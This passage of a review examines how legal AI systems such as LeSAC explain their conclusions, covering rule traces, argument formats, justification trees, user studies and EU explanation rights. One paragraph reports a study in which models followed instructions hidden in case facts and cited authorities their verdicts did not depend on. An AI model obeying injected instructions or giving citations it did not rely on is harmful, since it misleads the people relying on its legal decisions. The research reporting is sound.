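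*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a much better result on 225 scenarios under UK immigration rules, an invented statute on spacecraft and an invented insurance policy. When models translated the rules into formal ones and a solver applied them, the results matched the benchmark in all of them. Leading models that applied the rules directly made systematic mistakes with exceptions to exceptions, the pattern of the credit law's default, licence and ban. This supports using models to translate rules and a rule-based system to apply them. However, the benchmark's answers came from its own formal rules, so the test would not reveal a misreading of the law shared by those rules and the models' translations.

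The closest test to what LeSAC needs is *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), which has models produce rules with exceptions, obligations and permissions. It grades the rules on six questions, including whether a duty has become a permission, whether the conditions are right, and whether the model uses the same name for the same thing throughout. Consistent names matter because a norm about "insolvent" people will not match a fact about "bankrupt" ones. None of the questions covers how the rules are ranked, so even if a model passed all six, the designer might still have to decide which norm prevails.

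Even a low error rate in translating norms adds up over a whole list. Yu and Lu's list for hitting the tree contains seven norms. If each had a 95% chance of being translated correctly, and the errors were independent, all seven would be correct only about 70% of the time.

Some differences between translations reflect legal disputes rather than errors. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine leading models formalise ten provisions of EU law. A solver then searched for cases that each pair of versions would decide differently, and the method turned selected cases into concrete stories for a legal expert to examine. Versions with a similar structure did not reliably decide the cases the same way. Some of the disagreements matched controversies in the legal commentary, where a lawyer has to choose a reading, and the stories let the lawyer do so without reading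 the code.

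## How is the formal list turned into something people can read?

Even when the norms are translated correctly, the explanations are lists such as {n4, n5, p5}, which few passengers could understand. The oldest solution is to print the rules the program used, in something close to English.

### Printing the rules

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated much of the 1981 Act that defines British citizenship into Prolog, a language in which programs consist of logical rules. The program works backwards from a conclusion to its conditions and prompts the user for any missing facts. The user can type "why" to see which rule the answer is for, or "how" to see the rule behind a conclusion.

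In their example, Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983, and the program confirms that he is a British citizen on 16 January 1984. If the user types "how", it prints a general rule with the variables x, y and z, and then four things it can show:

1. Peter is alive on 16 January 1984.
2. He acquired citizenship on 3 May 1983 under section 1.1.
3. The first date is not earlier than the second.
4. He did not cease to be a citizen in between.

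Only the second item helps explain why Peter is a citizen, and the user has to type "how 2" to see the rule behind it. This kind of record is called a *rule trace*. It matches the program's reasoning exactly, so it is useful for finding faulty rules.

Other users have found traces frustrating. Bench-Capon, Coenen and Orton (1993), in *Argument-Based Explanation of the British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, collect their complaints, many of which concern MYCIN, an early expert system. Traces include every step, however trivial. In one example, a trace showing that a boy called Danny is at least ten years old includes the line "1983 = 1973 + 10". Traces also take no account of what the user has already asked, and they show which rules the program applied but not the reasons for those rules.

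### Arranging the output as an argument

Bench-Capon, Lowes and McEnery (1991), in *Argument-based explanation of logic programs*, had already proposed a remedy. They argue that a trace gives users a proof, which treats all its premises alike, when they want an argument, which selects the premises that will convince them. In their example, a man is old if he is over 70, unless he is Tibetan, because the example assumes that Tibetans live exceptionally long. A proof that John is old would include the premises that he is a man, that he is 80, that 80 is greater than 70, and that the program cannot show he is Tibetan, but most people need only his age.

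Logic alone does not show which condition matters most, so the programmer labels each condition with its role. A condition may identify the kind of thing the rule covers, supply data, test the data, or state an exception. The program uses these labels to arrange the output in a form adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In Toulmin's scheme, *data* support a *claim* through a *warrant*, which is a general rule. *Backing* supports the warrant, and a *rebuttal* gives the conditions under which the warrant fails.

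For an invented nationality law, the program produces three sentences. The first gives the data: Abel is a citizen of Eden because his father is one and Abel is 23. The second gives the rule, which requires a person to have a father who is a citizen and to be over 16. The third states that no exception applies, because Abel is not a murderer and has not been exiled.

LeSAC's explanations fit this scheme fairly well. For Roger's duty to stay sober, the main parts are:

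| In LeSAC | In Toulmin's scheme | In Roger's case |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conclusion | Claim | Roger must be sober |
| Accepted fact | Data | Roger is the only passenger |
| Norm | Warrant | Drivers must be sober |
| Principle | Backing | Drivers must be able to control the car |
| Rival argument | Rebuttal, loosely | Passengers need not be sober |
| Ranking | No equivalent | The driver's need for control takes priority |

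The 1991 program leaves out backing, but the 1993 nationality program restores it as a reference to the rule's source, which shows that the rule is law. A principle instead gives the rule's purpose. Someone who contests Roger's duty might want both the source and the purpose, but LeSAC's list cites no statute.

The usual pattern fits the rival argument less well. The exceptions in Abel's rebuttal do not apply to him, but Roger is a passenger, and the permission to drink is overridden only because of the ranking. The pattern would produce "Roger must be sober unless he is a passenger", which is false. The sentence should use "although" instead of "unless" and include the ranking.

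The nationality program presents its argument as a dialogue. The user asks why Danny is a citizen and learns the date he applied for registration. The user can then choose "so?", "presupposing?" or "unless?" from a menu to see the rule, its preconditions or its exceptions. Bench-Capon and colleagues consider this much clearer than the trace, although they did not test it on users. The dialogue takes work to prepare, and they often had to correct the role labels.

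Hiding trivial steps can also hide mistakes. The Act requires applicants to be at least ten when they apply, but the program checks Danny's age on the day someone consults it, in September 1991. Danny was 12 when he applied, so the error does not affect him. But someone who applied at eight and consulted the program a few years later would wrongly pass the test. The trace shows the 1991 date, which might alert a lawyer. In the dialogue, the user sees that date only after asking for more detail.

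### Labels and justification trees

Many current tools rely on text that programmers write for individual rules or conclusions. In xclingo, the programmer adds these labels as comments in the code, and the tool prints the labels of the rules and facts it used, with the names filled in. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, apply it to articles of the Italian Criminal Code. Slightly simplified, one of their explanations looks like this, with the reasons for each line indented below it:

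- It is evident that Carlo caused injuries to Beatrice
  - Carlo caused Beatrice to suffer a skin lesion
    - Carlo caused a skin lesion to Beatrice
  - Carlo had general intent to harm Beatrice

This is easy to read, but it differs from the program's reasoning in two ways. The rule requires the lesion to count as an illness, but the tree omits that step even though the programmers wrote a label for it. A defence lawyer might well dispute this step, since Dovier and colleagues describe two Italian rulings that disagree about whether neck pain is an illness. The tree also includes the words "It is evident that", which come from a label and correspond to nothing in the rule.

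Theseider Dupré's *Explainable Answer Set Programming for Legal Decision Support* applies xclingo to the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. Auxiliary steps have no labels, so they do not appear in the explanation tree. Conclusions that the program reaches by default appear without reasons under them. For instance, one tree lists a case as admissible without giving a reason, because the program treats cases as admissible unless it can show otherwise.

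Another tool, s(CASP), prints a *justification tree*, which shows how each conclusion follows from others. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2020) describes two ways to put these trees into words. Generic patterns work for any program but produce stilted sentences, while text written for particular rules reads better and lets the programmer choose which steps to explain. A program can also combine related statements. *An NLG pipeline for a legal expert system* (2021) reduces the result of a rock, paper, scissors game to a short explanation that Alice wins because she throws paper and Bob throws rock, and paper beats rock.

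Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023), in *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)*, use s(CASP) to decide who may have a place at a publicly funded school in Madrid. The tree for their third student runs roughly as follows:

- Student 3 may obtain a place
  - The student meets a common requirement, as part of a large family
  - The student meets a specific requirement, because the school is near the family's home or work
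    - *Force majeure* holds, by assumption
  - There is no evidence that an exception applies

The student actually lives outside the school's district. The rules allow students from other districts in cases of *force majeure*, such as a storm that closes their own school, and the program represents this by treating the school as near. It then prints the same label as for a student who lives nearby. A separate label for the *force majeure* rule could make the difference clear.

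The assumption is also easy to miss, although the student does not get a place without it. Sergot and colleagues suggest a better format, in which the answer itself includes the conditions that the program cannot check: "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character."

Refusals take longer to explain than approvals, because the program has to show that the applicant fails every way of getting a place. Explaining the first student's approval takes 11 lines, and explaining the second student's refusal takes 19. The second student lacks an English certificate, but the tree also goes through each discretionary criterion the school might have applied, including one for foreign students. Someone who wants to appeal may need all 19 lines, but most applicants would want to see first that the certificate is missing.

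Blawx, a web tool that lets people without programming experience encode laws by fitting blocks together, also uses s(CASP). According to *Blawx Development Update and Other News* (2022), its explanations refer to the passages of legislation behind the rules, which LeSAC's list does not. Readers can therefore compare the rules with the statute. This is important because, as the research project COHUBICOL points out, Blawx's output might be legally unsound if someone has translated the provisions badly.

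### Showing which assumptions matter

A tree shows how the program reached one conclusion. A graph of arguments and attacks can also show what would have to change for the program to reach a different conclusion.

*AF-XRAY* (Xia, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) places unattacked arguments at the bottom of the graph, the arguments they defeat one layer up, and so on, so that the reasons for an argument's status always lie below it. Accepted arguments are blue, rejected ones orange and undecided ones yellow. It plays down attacks that make no difference to the result.

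One example is *Pierson v. Post*, an American case about who owned a hunted fox. One argument is that pursuit alone does not make an animal yours, and another is that you don't need to physically seize an animal to own it. These arguments attack each other, which leaves them and three others undecided. AF-XRAY then looks for *critical attacks*, the smallest sets of attacks that one could suspend to settle every argument. Suspending the second argument's attack on the first makes the first win, and vice versa.

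If the credit law did not rank s4, the norm about bans, against s2, the norm about licences, the critical attacks would be those between the ban argument and the licence argument. Suspending the licence argument's attack has the same effect as ranking s4 above s2. The graph would therefore show the designer which two norms need ranking, but not which order the law supports.

*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) combines a graph with explanations in plain English. Users can switch assumptions and rules on or off, or change which of two conflicting rules takes priority. When they switch something on or off, the program first shows which conclusions would change. In a model of *Popov v. Hayashi*, a dispute about who owned a baseball, adding an assumption about equity makes it an open question whether the two men should split the proceeds equally. Without that assumption, the program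 has no argument about an equal split.

The explanations also list arguments for the opposite conclusion that failed to attack because of a preference. In Roger's case, this would include the permission to drink, which is missing from LeSAC's list. But the number of arguments can be a problem, since the baseball case alone produces 77, so Bowers and colleagues limit the explanation to counter-arguments that can affect the result.

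### One list in three versions

The choice of format also affects what a reader learns. Consider the list for Roger's duty to stay sober, with n4 corrected and the losing norm and deciding ranking added, as earlier sections proposed. As a bare list, it looks like this:

- n4: Roger is the only passenger ⇒ Roger is a driver
- n5: Roger is a driver ⇒ O(Roger is sober)
- p5: drivers must be able to control the car and watch the road
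- n6: Roger is a passenger ⇒ P(Roger is not sober)
- p6: passengers do not bear the driver's responsibility
- p6 < p5

A designer can check each item against the code, and a program can compare two lists to show what an amendment changed. But readers have to know the notation, work out for themselves that Roger is the only passenger, and match each principle to its norm.

The same material can form a paragraph, with the decisive fact first:

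> Roger must stay sober because he is the only passenger. The law treats an only passenger as a driver, and drivers must be sober so that they can control the car and watch the road. Passengers may normally drink, since they do not have the driver's responsibility, but here the driver's need to control the car takes priority.

The paragraph needs no notation and shows how the steps fit together, but it no longer distinguishes norms from principles, and without the identifiers a lawyer cannot easily look them up. Words such as "because" and "since" must also be accurate. The list only assigns p5 to n5, whereas the paragraph presents p5 as the reason for n5. Yu and Lu intend this, but if a designer had assigned the wrong principle, the paragraph would make the mistake sound like sensible reasoning.

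The third version answers questions one at a time:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why does Roger have to stay sober? | He is the only passenger. |
| Why does that matter? | The law treats an only passenger as a driver, and drivers must be sober. |
| What is the purpose of that rule? | Drivers must be able to control the car and watch the road. |
| Aren't passengers allowed to drink? | Normally they are, because they do not bear the driver's responsibility. Here the driver's need for control takes priority. |
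| What if there were a second passenger? | The list does not contain the answer. |

Readers can stop as soon as they are satisfied, and they take part in the argument. Bench-Capon, in *The Long and Winding Road*, regards this active engagement as a key difference between an argument and a proof. The drawback is that a reader who stops after the first answer never learns about the permission for passengers. Readers would naturally ask the last question, but the program would have to run again with different facts to answer it. With those facts, norm n4 would no longer apply, so on these norms Roger could drink.

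### Having a language model write the text

A language model can write fluent paragraphs and answer questions nobody anticipated, but it may also leave out a reason or add one. People do this too. Yu and Lu's own prose version of the list for protecting Roger leaves out n7, the norm that classifies a driver as a living citizen. This is the step people would dispute if an automated system replaced Roger.

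ABDA-NL limits what its language model can get wrong. The argument engine alone decides which conclusions to accept, and fixed templates produce the main explanation. The language model answers further questions, using the case documents and the engine's results. Before the user sees an answer, the program checks that the cited documents exist and that each quotation appears word for word in the passages it gave the model. If an answer fails, the model gets one more attempt. If that fails too, the user sees a short notice instead.

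Bowers and colleagues also test each model before they offer it to users. It must pass every test case on every run, and whenever it reports that a conclusion is accepted, rejected or undecided, that report must match the engine's result.

These checks would catch an invented quotation, and the tests should exclude models that often misreport results, but neither would necessarily catch a missing reason. An answer about Roger could correctly report that he must be sober and quote the law accurately, yet never mention the permission for passengers. It could also join two true statements with a "because" that the engine's reasoning does not support. Bowers and colleagues do not report how often either happens.

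The risk is greater when a language model makes the decision as well as explaining it. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) replaced the statute or precedent that a model had named with an unrelated one, while keeping the facts of the case the same. They found that naming an authority is a poor indication that the verdict depends on it. In a separate test, the five main models followed an instruction hidden in the facts of the case between 73.3% and 96.4% of the time, far more often than replacing the legal authority changed the verdict.

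With LeSAC, a program could at least compare the text with the list. It could require the model to mark each sentence with the norms, principles or rankings it expresses, and reject any text that omits an item or contains an unmarked sentence. If the marks were accurate, this would catch a paragraph that left out n6. It would not catch a sentence marked n6 that told Roger passengers *must* drink, so someone would still have to compare the wording with the norm.

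## Do such explanations give lawyers what they need?

An accurate paragraph about Roger's duty to stay sober may still be of little use to the lawyer who has to defend him. Studies of explanations measure at least four different things:

- *comprehension*: whether readers can state correctly why the system reached its conclusion, and predict what it would conclude in a slightly different case;
- *satisfaction*: whether they find the explanation clear, useful or convincing;
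- *agreement*: whether they accept the conclusion;
- *ability to challenge*: whether they can find a mistake in the reasoning or build a case against it.

These do not always go together. A lawyer might find the sobriety list clear and accept its conclusion without noticing that its norms, as printed, establish only that Roger *ought to be* a driver. A lawyer who noticed the gap would be less satisfied with the list but better able to defend Roger.

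Iatrou, in *A normative model of explanation for binary classification legal AI*, builds on one of the central arguments for explaining legal AI, that legal practitioners must be able to challenge a system's output. The explanation therefore needs a form they can evaluate. In Iatrou's example, anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a 12-month period must pay tax there on their worldwide income. Alice has done this, so she owes the tax. A lawyer would hardly dispute the logic, but might well dispute whether Alice "lives" in Italy. Iatrou points out that experts decide whether facts fall under a legal concept, and that their ethical and political beliefs influence the decision.

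Iatrou concludes that rule-based systems can reach the highest of three degrees of explainability, while machine learning cannot reach even the lowest. The argument is theoretical, and Iatrou did not test it on lawyers.

### Asking human rights lawyers

The closest test of argument-based explanations is in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* by Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023). They built two tools for the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. One predicts whether the Court will find a violation of Article 6, the right to a fair trial. The other helps lawyers determine whether an application is admissible, that is, whether the Court can consider it.

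Both tools use an *abstract dialectical framework*, in which each statement has a condition for accepting it. For example, applicants have victim status if they are direct, indirect or potential victims and have not lost that status through redress. The user answers questions, and the tool combines the answers into intermediate conclusions and then a recommendation.

Lawyers evaluated only the admissibility tool. In a pilot study, two of three lawyers found the justifications sensible and understandable, and all three found the information easy to take in. Fourteen lawyers who work with the Court then tried a web version and filled in a questionnaire. Most agreed that the explanations justified the decisions and were easy to read, and almost all found the tool useful. Collenette and colleagues reduced the answers to "positive" and "negative", so the results do not distinguish strong from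 mild approval.

These answers mostly measure satisfaction. The question about whether the explanations justified the decisions comes closer to measuring agreement, but the study did not test whether the lawyers understood the reasoning or could find an error in it. It also had no comparison group that received a different kind of explanation.

The lawyers' comments are at least as informative as their ratings. One wanted a checklist of one or two pages instead of a long series of questions. Another asked for references to the most important cases or more substantive explanations from the Court's case law. Collenette and colleagues take this to mean that lawyers want to know why the stated reasons are correct, and suggest linking each condition to the statute or case behind it. LeSAC's list cites no statute or case, so it would not meet this request.

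The Article 6 tool matched the Court's decisions in 97% of 40 cases. This figure measures the accuracy of its predictions, not the quality of its explanations, and it depends on the answers that someone enters. The single error came from a wrong answer about the case. Some questions require the user to judge the point that the parties dispute, such as "Was there equality of arms?", meaning whether both sides had a fair opportunity to present their case. If the user answers yes, the explanation lists equality of arms as a reason for the outcome. A lawyer who disagrees can see where that answer entered the reasoning, but not what supports it.

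LeSAC has the same limitation, because it treats accepted facts as settled. If a designer enters "Roger is a driver" as a fact, the explanation contains no argument for it that his lawyer could attack.

A sample explanation from the Article 6 tool, for a case with no violation, contains nearly 50 statements. Collenette and colleagues observe that usually only one point in a case is disputed and that points both sides accept need no discussion, but the sample gives every condition the same space. It also contains a mistake. In the model, a case is admissible only if the applicant has suffered a disadvantage, but in the sample the applicant suffered no disadvantage and the case is "therefore admissible".

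So the study gives some evidence that lawyers like explanations that trace a conclusion back through legal conditions. It does not test LeSAC's distinctive features, because the tool neither ranks norms nor shows the principles behind them.

### Highlighted text instead of arguments

Other legal studies have tested a different kind of explanation. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques*, trained a language classifier to predict from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages of that text that mattered most for each prediction. These passages contain no legal argument.

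One legal expert read the facts of ten cases and marked the passages that supported a violation. A second expert saw only the passages and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that there was one. The passages from ISR met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and those from MaRC met neither in seven.

Many of the extracts were fragments, such as "stated that, based" or part of a date. Yet MaRC had scored best on both automatic measures of how strongly the prediction depended on the extracted text, so a prediction can depend heavily on text that means nothing to a lawyer.

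The human expert chose fewer and longer passages, 91 compared with MaRC's 168, and usually kept whole paragraphs. These preserved the order of events, which is often crucial in fair-trial cases. LeSAC's list would avoid the broken sentences, but it omits the facts. The comparison is limited because the documents contained only facts, so the expert had no norms to choose from. The study also had only one evaluator and ten cases.

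Namazov and colleagues tried to replace this evaluator with three small open language models. The best of them scored 0.29 for agreement on sufficiency, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The uncertainty was so large that the true value could have been zero. Larger models might do better, but these results don't justify replacing lawyers with a model in such tests.

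In *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective*, Górski and Ramakrishna (2021) also examined a legal text classifier, comparing LIME, the method from the earlier bank example, with SHAP and Grad-CAM. All three methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and none produces an argument from norms. Górski and Ramakrishna noted that research on users' experience of such methods lagged behind development of the methods.

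### What a litigator has to prove

Yu and Lu designed their explanations for people who develop autonomous vehicles, but lawyers might want to use them in court after an accident. In *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger work out what lawyers would need by examining the legal requirements for a damages claim, without surveying litigators.

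A claimant suing the producer generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. For example, a sensor may have failed, or the producer may not have designed or trained the system for the conditions in which it operated. A claimant suing the user usually has to prove that the user was at fault or breached a duty, and that this caused the harm. The court then needs to know when the user could rely on the system, whether the user could override it, and what information the user had.

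Courts may also want evidence from outside the accident, such as how often the whole fleet malfunctions and whether the producer marketed the system as fully autonomous. Buiten and colleagues add that courts may ask which explanations the user received before and during the journey. If the car never told Roger that he might have to take over, it would be harder to blame him for failing to do so.

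Xu, Zhan and Taylor (2024), in *What to Explain and How?*, reach similar conclusions from a review of 31 papers, 15 of which concern lawyers' needs in cases about autonomous cars. Lawyers need to know how the car works and when it may fail, and the explanation must reflect the system's actual reasoning. They also need the parties' accounts of the accident, which may be unreliable or irrelevant. Xu and colleagues did not test any explanations on lawyers either.

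Suppose the car avoids Pongo by steering into the tree, as in Yu and Lu's second case, but Roger is injured and sues the manufacturer. His lawyer would find the following in the list for hitting the tree:

| What the lawyer needs to establish | What the list contributes |
|---|---|
| What happened | Nothing about speed, braking or sensor readings |
| Whether the design was defective | The norms for swerving, and the ranking that ruled out hard braking |
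| Whether the equipment was defective | Nothing, including failure rates |
| What caused the injury | The reasons for choosing the tree, but not whether braking would have prevented the injury |
| Whether Roger was at fault | Nothing about his duties, warnings or ability to take over |

The list is most useful for a claim about the car's design. It shows that the safety of citizens' lives outranks the principle that favours animals over property. Yet n6, the norm that directs the car into the tree, rests on the lower-ranked principle. No norm in the list requires the car to check that the impact is safe for the passenger; Yu and Lu assume it is. The lawyer could argue that a reasonable designer would have added such a check. The lawyer would probably need an expert and many test runs to find this weakness in a neural network.

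The list doesn't help if the car mistook a plastic bag for a dog, because LeSAC would receive "Pongo is a dog" as an accepted fact and produce the same explanation as it would for a real dog. A lawyer would therefore also need a record of what the sensors detected and how the system turned this into facts.

Counterfactual explanations, which identify a change that would have led to a different result, could help establish causation. Buiten and colleagues warn that current techniques do not distinguish causes from correlations well enough. That problem is smaller for a system with explicit rules, because one can remove a norm and run the system again. But this shows only how the norm affected the car's decision. Someone still has to reconstruct the accident to find out whether a different decision would have spared Roger the injury.

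A list of acceptable norms also does not show that the outcome was lawful. Buiten and colleagues point out that the legal question in a discrimination case is whether the outcome violated someone's right, not whether the data were biased. The German motorway toll discussed earlier raises the same problem, since neither of its norms mentioned nationality.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

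The law itself sometimes requires an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a decision about them solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The information must be concise, intelligible and in plain language. In most such cases, people can also demand human intervention and contest the decision.

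The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). According to the judgment, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" when it calculated her score, and it cited trade secrecy to avoid disclosing more.

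In 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough, but the company gave CK no further information. When she tried to enforce the ruling, a court in Vienna asked an expert what the company had to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated the same way in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

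The CJEU approached the question from the position of the person who receives the explanation. As its press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the ruling:

- The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.
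- Merely disclosing an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.
- If the organisation claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests involved. National law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

The formula on the expert's list would therefore not be enough by itself. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that a detailed description of every step does not meet the duty either. This is a reason not to give people a full rule trace, such as the one that included "1983 = 1973 + 10".

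The credit law from the earlier sections shows how LeSAC's list compares with the ruling. Suppose an authority automatically bars the insolvent licence holder from credit activity and sends the ban list, {s5, s4, q4}. The list is short, and its two norms describe the procedure well once someone puts them into plain language. But it does not show which personal data the authority used. The licence holder can infer that the authority recorded an insolvency, but not where the record came from or how old it is, which a lawyer needs to know if the record is wrong.

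The word "principles" can also mislead, because in the ruling it appears to refer to how the system makes decisions, whereas in LeSAC it refers to the aims behind legal norms, such as q4. Including q4 may help the licence holder understand the ban, but it does not replace an account of how the authority used the data.

The CJEU's suggestion about different data is easier to follow with Rotolo and Sartor's minimal changes than with Yu and Lu's definition. The authority could tell the licence holder that the licence would have prevailed without the insolvency. The lawyer would know from that one sentence which fact to investigate first.

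The ruling also bears on the manufacturer's preference for hitting a tree rather than a street lamp. A car's manoeuvre is probably not the kind of decision about a person that the GDPR covers. But if a lender's system contained a similar commercial preference, the lender could not keep it from the authorities or courts merely by calling it a trade secret.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a more explicit right to demand "clear and meaningful" explanations of decisions that significantly affect them and that rely on certain high-risk AI systems. The explanation must cover the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. The right also applies when a human makes the final decision using the system's output.

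A list of norms could give many of the main elements of a decision, but it would not explain the system's role. If an official rejected an application after LeSAC recommended rejection, the applicant would also need to know whether the official had considered the case independently. Article 86 covers stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, but not the driving system of Roger's car.

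It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) gave the date as 2 August 2027, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force in July 2026 and changed the timetable (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

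SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that these new dates concern Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so one could argue that it has applied since the general date in August 2026. But Section 1 of Chapter III determines which systems are high-risk, and without it, it is doubtful that Article 86 has anything to apply to. Until 2 December 2027, a lawyer would be safer relying on the GDPR where it covers the decision.

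### Does argumentation fit these duties best?

Prajescu and Confalonieri argue that argumentation meets the requirements of the GDPR and the AI Act better than other ways of explaining legal AI. They compare four types of explanation:

| Type | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from similar cases | Easy for people to grasp | Does not state the underlying rule |
| Rules | Traceable and explicit | Rigid, and fails where no rule applies |
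| Hybrids of rules and examples | Combine a principle with an illustration | Difficult to build |
| Arguments | Open to challenge and revision | Require formal modelling and more computation |

They favor explanations built from arguments because, they say, legal decisions emerge from a dispute. The parties raise exceptions, answer each other's claims and bring new information, and an argumentation system can represent this. It can also give a judge a detailed explanation and a layperson a simpler one.

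The comparison becomes less convincing when Prajescu and Confalonieri conclude that explanations by example or by rule do not comply with EU law because people cannot challenge them. The GDPR gives people the right to contest the *decision*, whatever form the explanation takes. A licence holder who learns that the law bans insolvent people can reply that the insolvency record is false, even if the explanation contains no counter-arguments. The CJEU also specifically mentioned explanations of how different data would have changed the result, but Prajescu and Confalonieri classify such counterfactuals mainly as examples, which they consider non-compliant.

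Rule-based and argument-based explanations are not sharply distinct. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe a precedent as two conflicting rules and a priority between them, and count this as a rule-based explanation. LeSAC builds its arguments from the same materials. An argument-based explanation can add the losing side's case and the reason it lost. LeSAC's current definition omits both, so the system would gain little of the advantage that Prajescu and Confalonieri attribute to argumentation.

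One of their examples also shows how easily a plausible explanation can be wrong. A publisher accuses a blogger, Bob, of unlawfully quoting a new book. Under the Italian rule they cite, quotation is lawful if the blogger credits the author and title *and* quotes for discussion or criticism. In their graph, Bob's argument that he gave credit attacks the publisher's claim, and nothing attacks Bob's argument. The publisher's claim therefore cannot belong to any complete extension, yet Prajescu and Confalonieri report that the publisher wins. Neither side's main claim survives the attacks they list.

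The graph also misrepresents the law, because giving credit should defeat the publisher's claim only when combined with a permitted purpose. A system like the one Collenette and colleagues use could express this as a joint condition.

Prajescu and Confalonieri argue that the transparent structure of arguments makes errors easier to identify. The example partly supports them, since anyone with the list of attacks can find the mistake. But a lawyer who read only that the publisher won because Bob profited from the article and harmed sales might well accept the explanation.

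They acknowledge that researchers still have to test such systems in judicial settings before courts can use them. A useful trial could give one group of lawyers only the winning argument, and another group both arguments and the ranking that decided between them. The researchers could put deliberate errors in some of the explanations and count how many lawyers in each group found them, not just ask whether the lawyers liked the explanations.

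## Do people without legal training understand them?

Yu and Lu write that the English paraphrases of their explanations of Roger's case are "very easy to be understood." They don't say this about the formal lists, and they report no test with users.

The paraphrases are plain enough that a reader could probably repeat them, for example that the only passenger takes on the driver's responsibility and that drivers have to be sober so that they can control the car. But repeating an explanation is a weak test of comprehension. Suppose an insolvent person without a licence reads only that credit activity is forbidden by default. They could easily repeat that, but if a researcher asked whether a licence would lift the prohibition, they would probably say yes unless they had heard of the separate ban on insolvent people.

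The paraphrases also read better than the norms themselves. In the English version, Roger has to take the driver's responsibility, which obscures the difference between having to be a driver and being one. A test of the paraphrases would therefore partly measure how well Yu and Lu write, and would show less about whether Definition 11 selects the right material.

### Fraud complaints to the Dutch police

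The Dutch police's tool for complaints about online trade fraud also applies legal rules. In *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2021) built a mock version to test explanations of its advice on the public, in two survey experiments with 1,722 people in total. Everyone filled in a complaint and received the same recommendation with a randomly assigned explanation, then decided whether to file a report.

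The first experiment, with 717 people, compared explanations of the tool's procedure, of the reasons for the particular recommendation, and of both. All three increased trust by similar amounts, and Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues call the increase major. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, added instructions for getting the outcome they wanted, which had a small but real effect on trust. These instructions resemble Rotolo and Sartor's minimal changes, but include only changes that the person can make.

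The published article, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), adds that people who received an explanation were more likely to follow the recommendation. It suggests that citizens may trust the government more because they see it trying to explain, whatever the explanation contains. An early summary, Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, had reported a clearer difference between the types of explanation, with reasons for the specific decision raising trust substantially and information about the procedure raising it only a little.

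If the effort is what raises trust, then trust is a poor guide to what an explanation should contain. A list for Roger that left out the permission for passengers could raise trust as much as a complete list. The experiments also cannot show whether explanations help people recognise bad advice, because everyone received the same recommendation.

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), from the same team, used scenarios about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, and found that explaining the algorithm's decision affected trust more than making the algorithm accessible. This fits the EU court's view that disclosing an algorithm is not enough, although the court was concerned with whether people can understand and contest a decision, not whether they trust it.

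Nieuwenhuizen's later doctoral thesis, which Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government* summarises, concludes that no single form of transparency suits citizens, regulators and journalists alike. It also concludes that organisations that have to account for their algorithms often improve them, a benefit that does not depend on readers. Yu and Lu's lists could help in this way, since anyone who writes out the sobriety list has a chance to notice that n4 does not lead to n5.

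### Tenants and landlords in Quebec

Westermann (2023) describes JusticeBot, a web tool that gives tenants and landlords in Quebec information about their disputes. It leads users through the legal conditions one by one. For example, a landlord may be able to end a lease if the tenant often pays late and this causes the landlord serious harm ("serious prejudice"). The tool shows how judges applied this condition in earlier cases and leaves the landlord to judge, by comparison, whether the harm is serious. At the end, the user sees the law that applies to their answers and the outcomes of similar cases.

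By March 2023 people had used JusticeBot more than 17,000 times, and 86% of those who answered a survey said they would recommend it. By May the count had passed 20,000, and 35 people had completed the survey:

| Response | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Would recommend the tool | 89% | 31 |
| Had a good understanding of possible next steps | 66% | 23 |
| Had the information needed to understand their situation | 63% | 22 |

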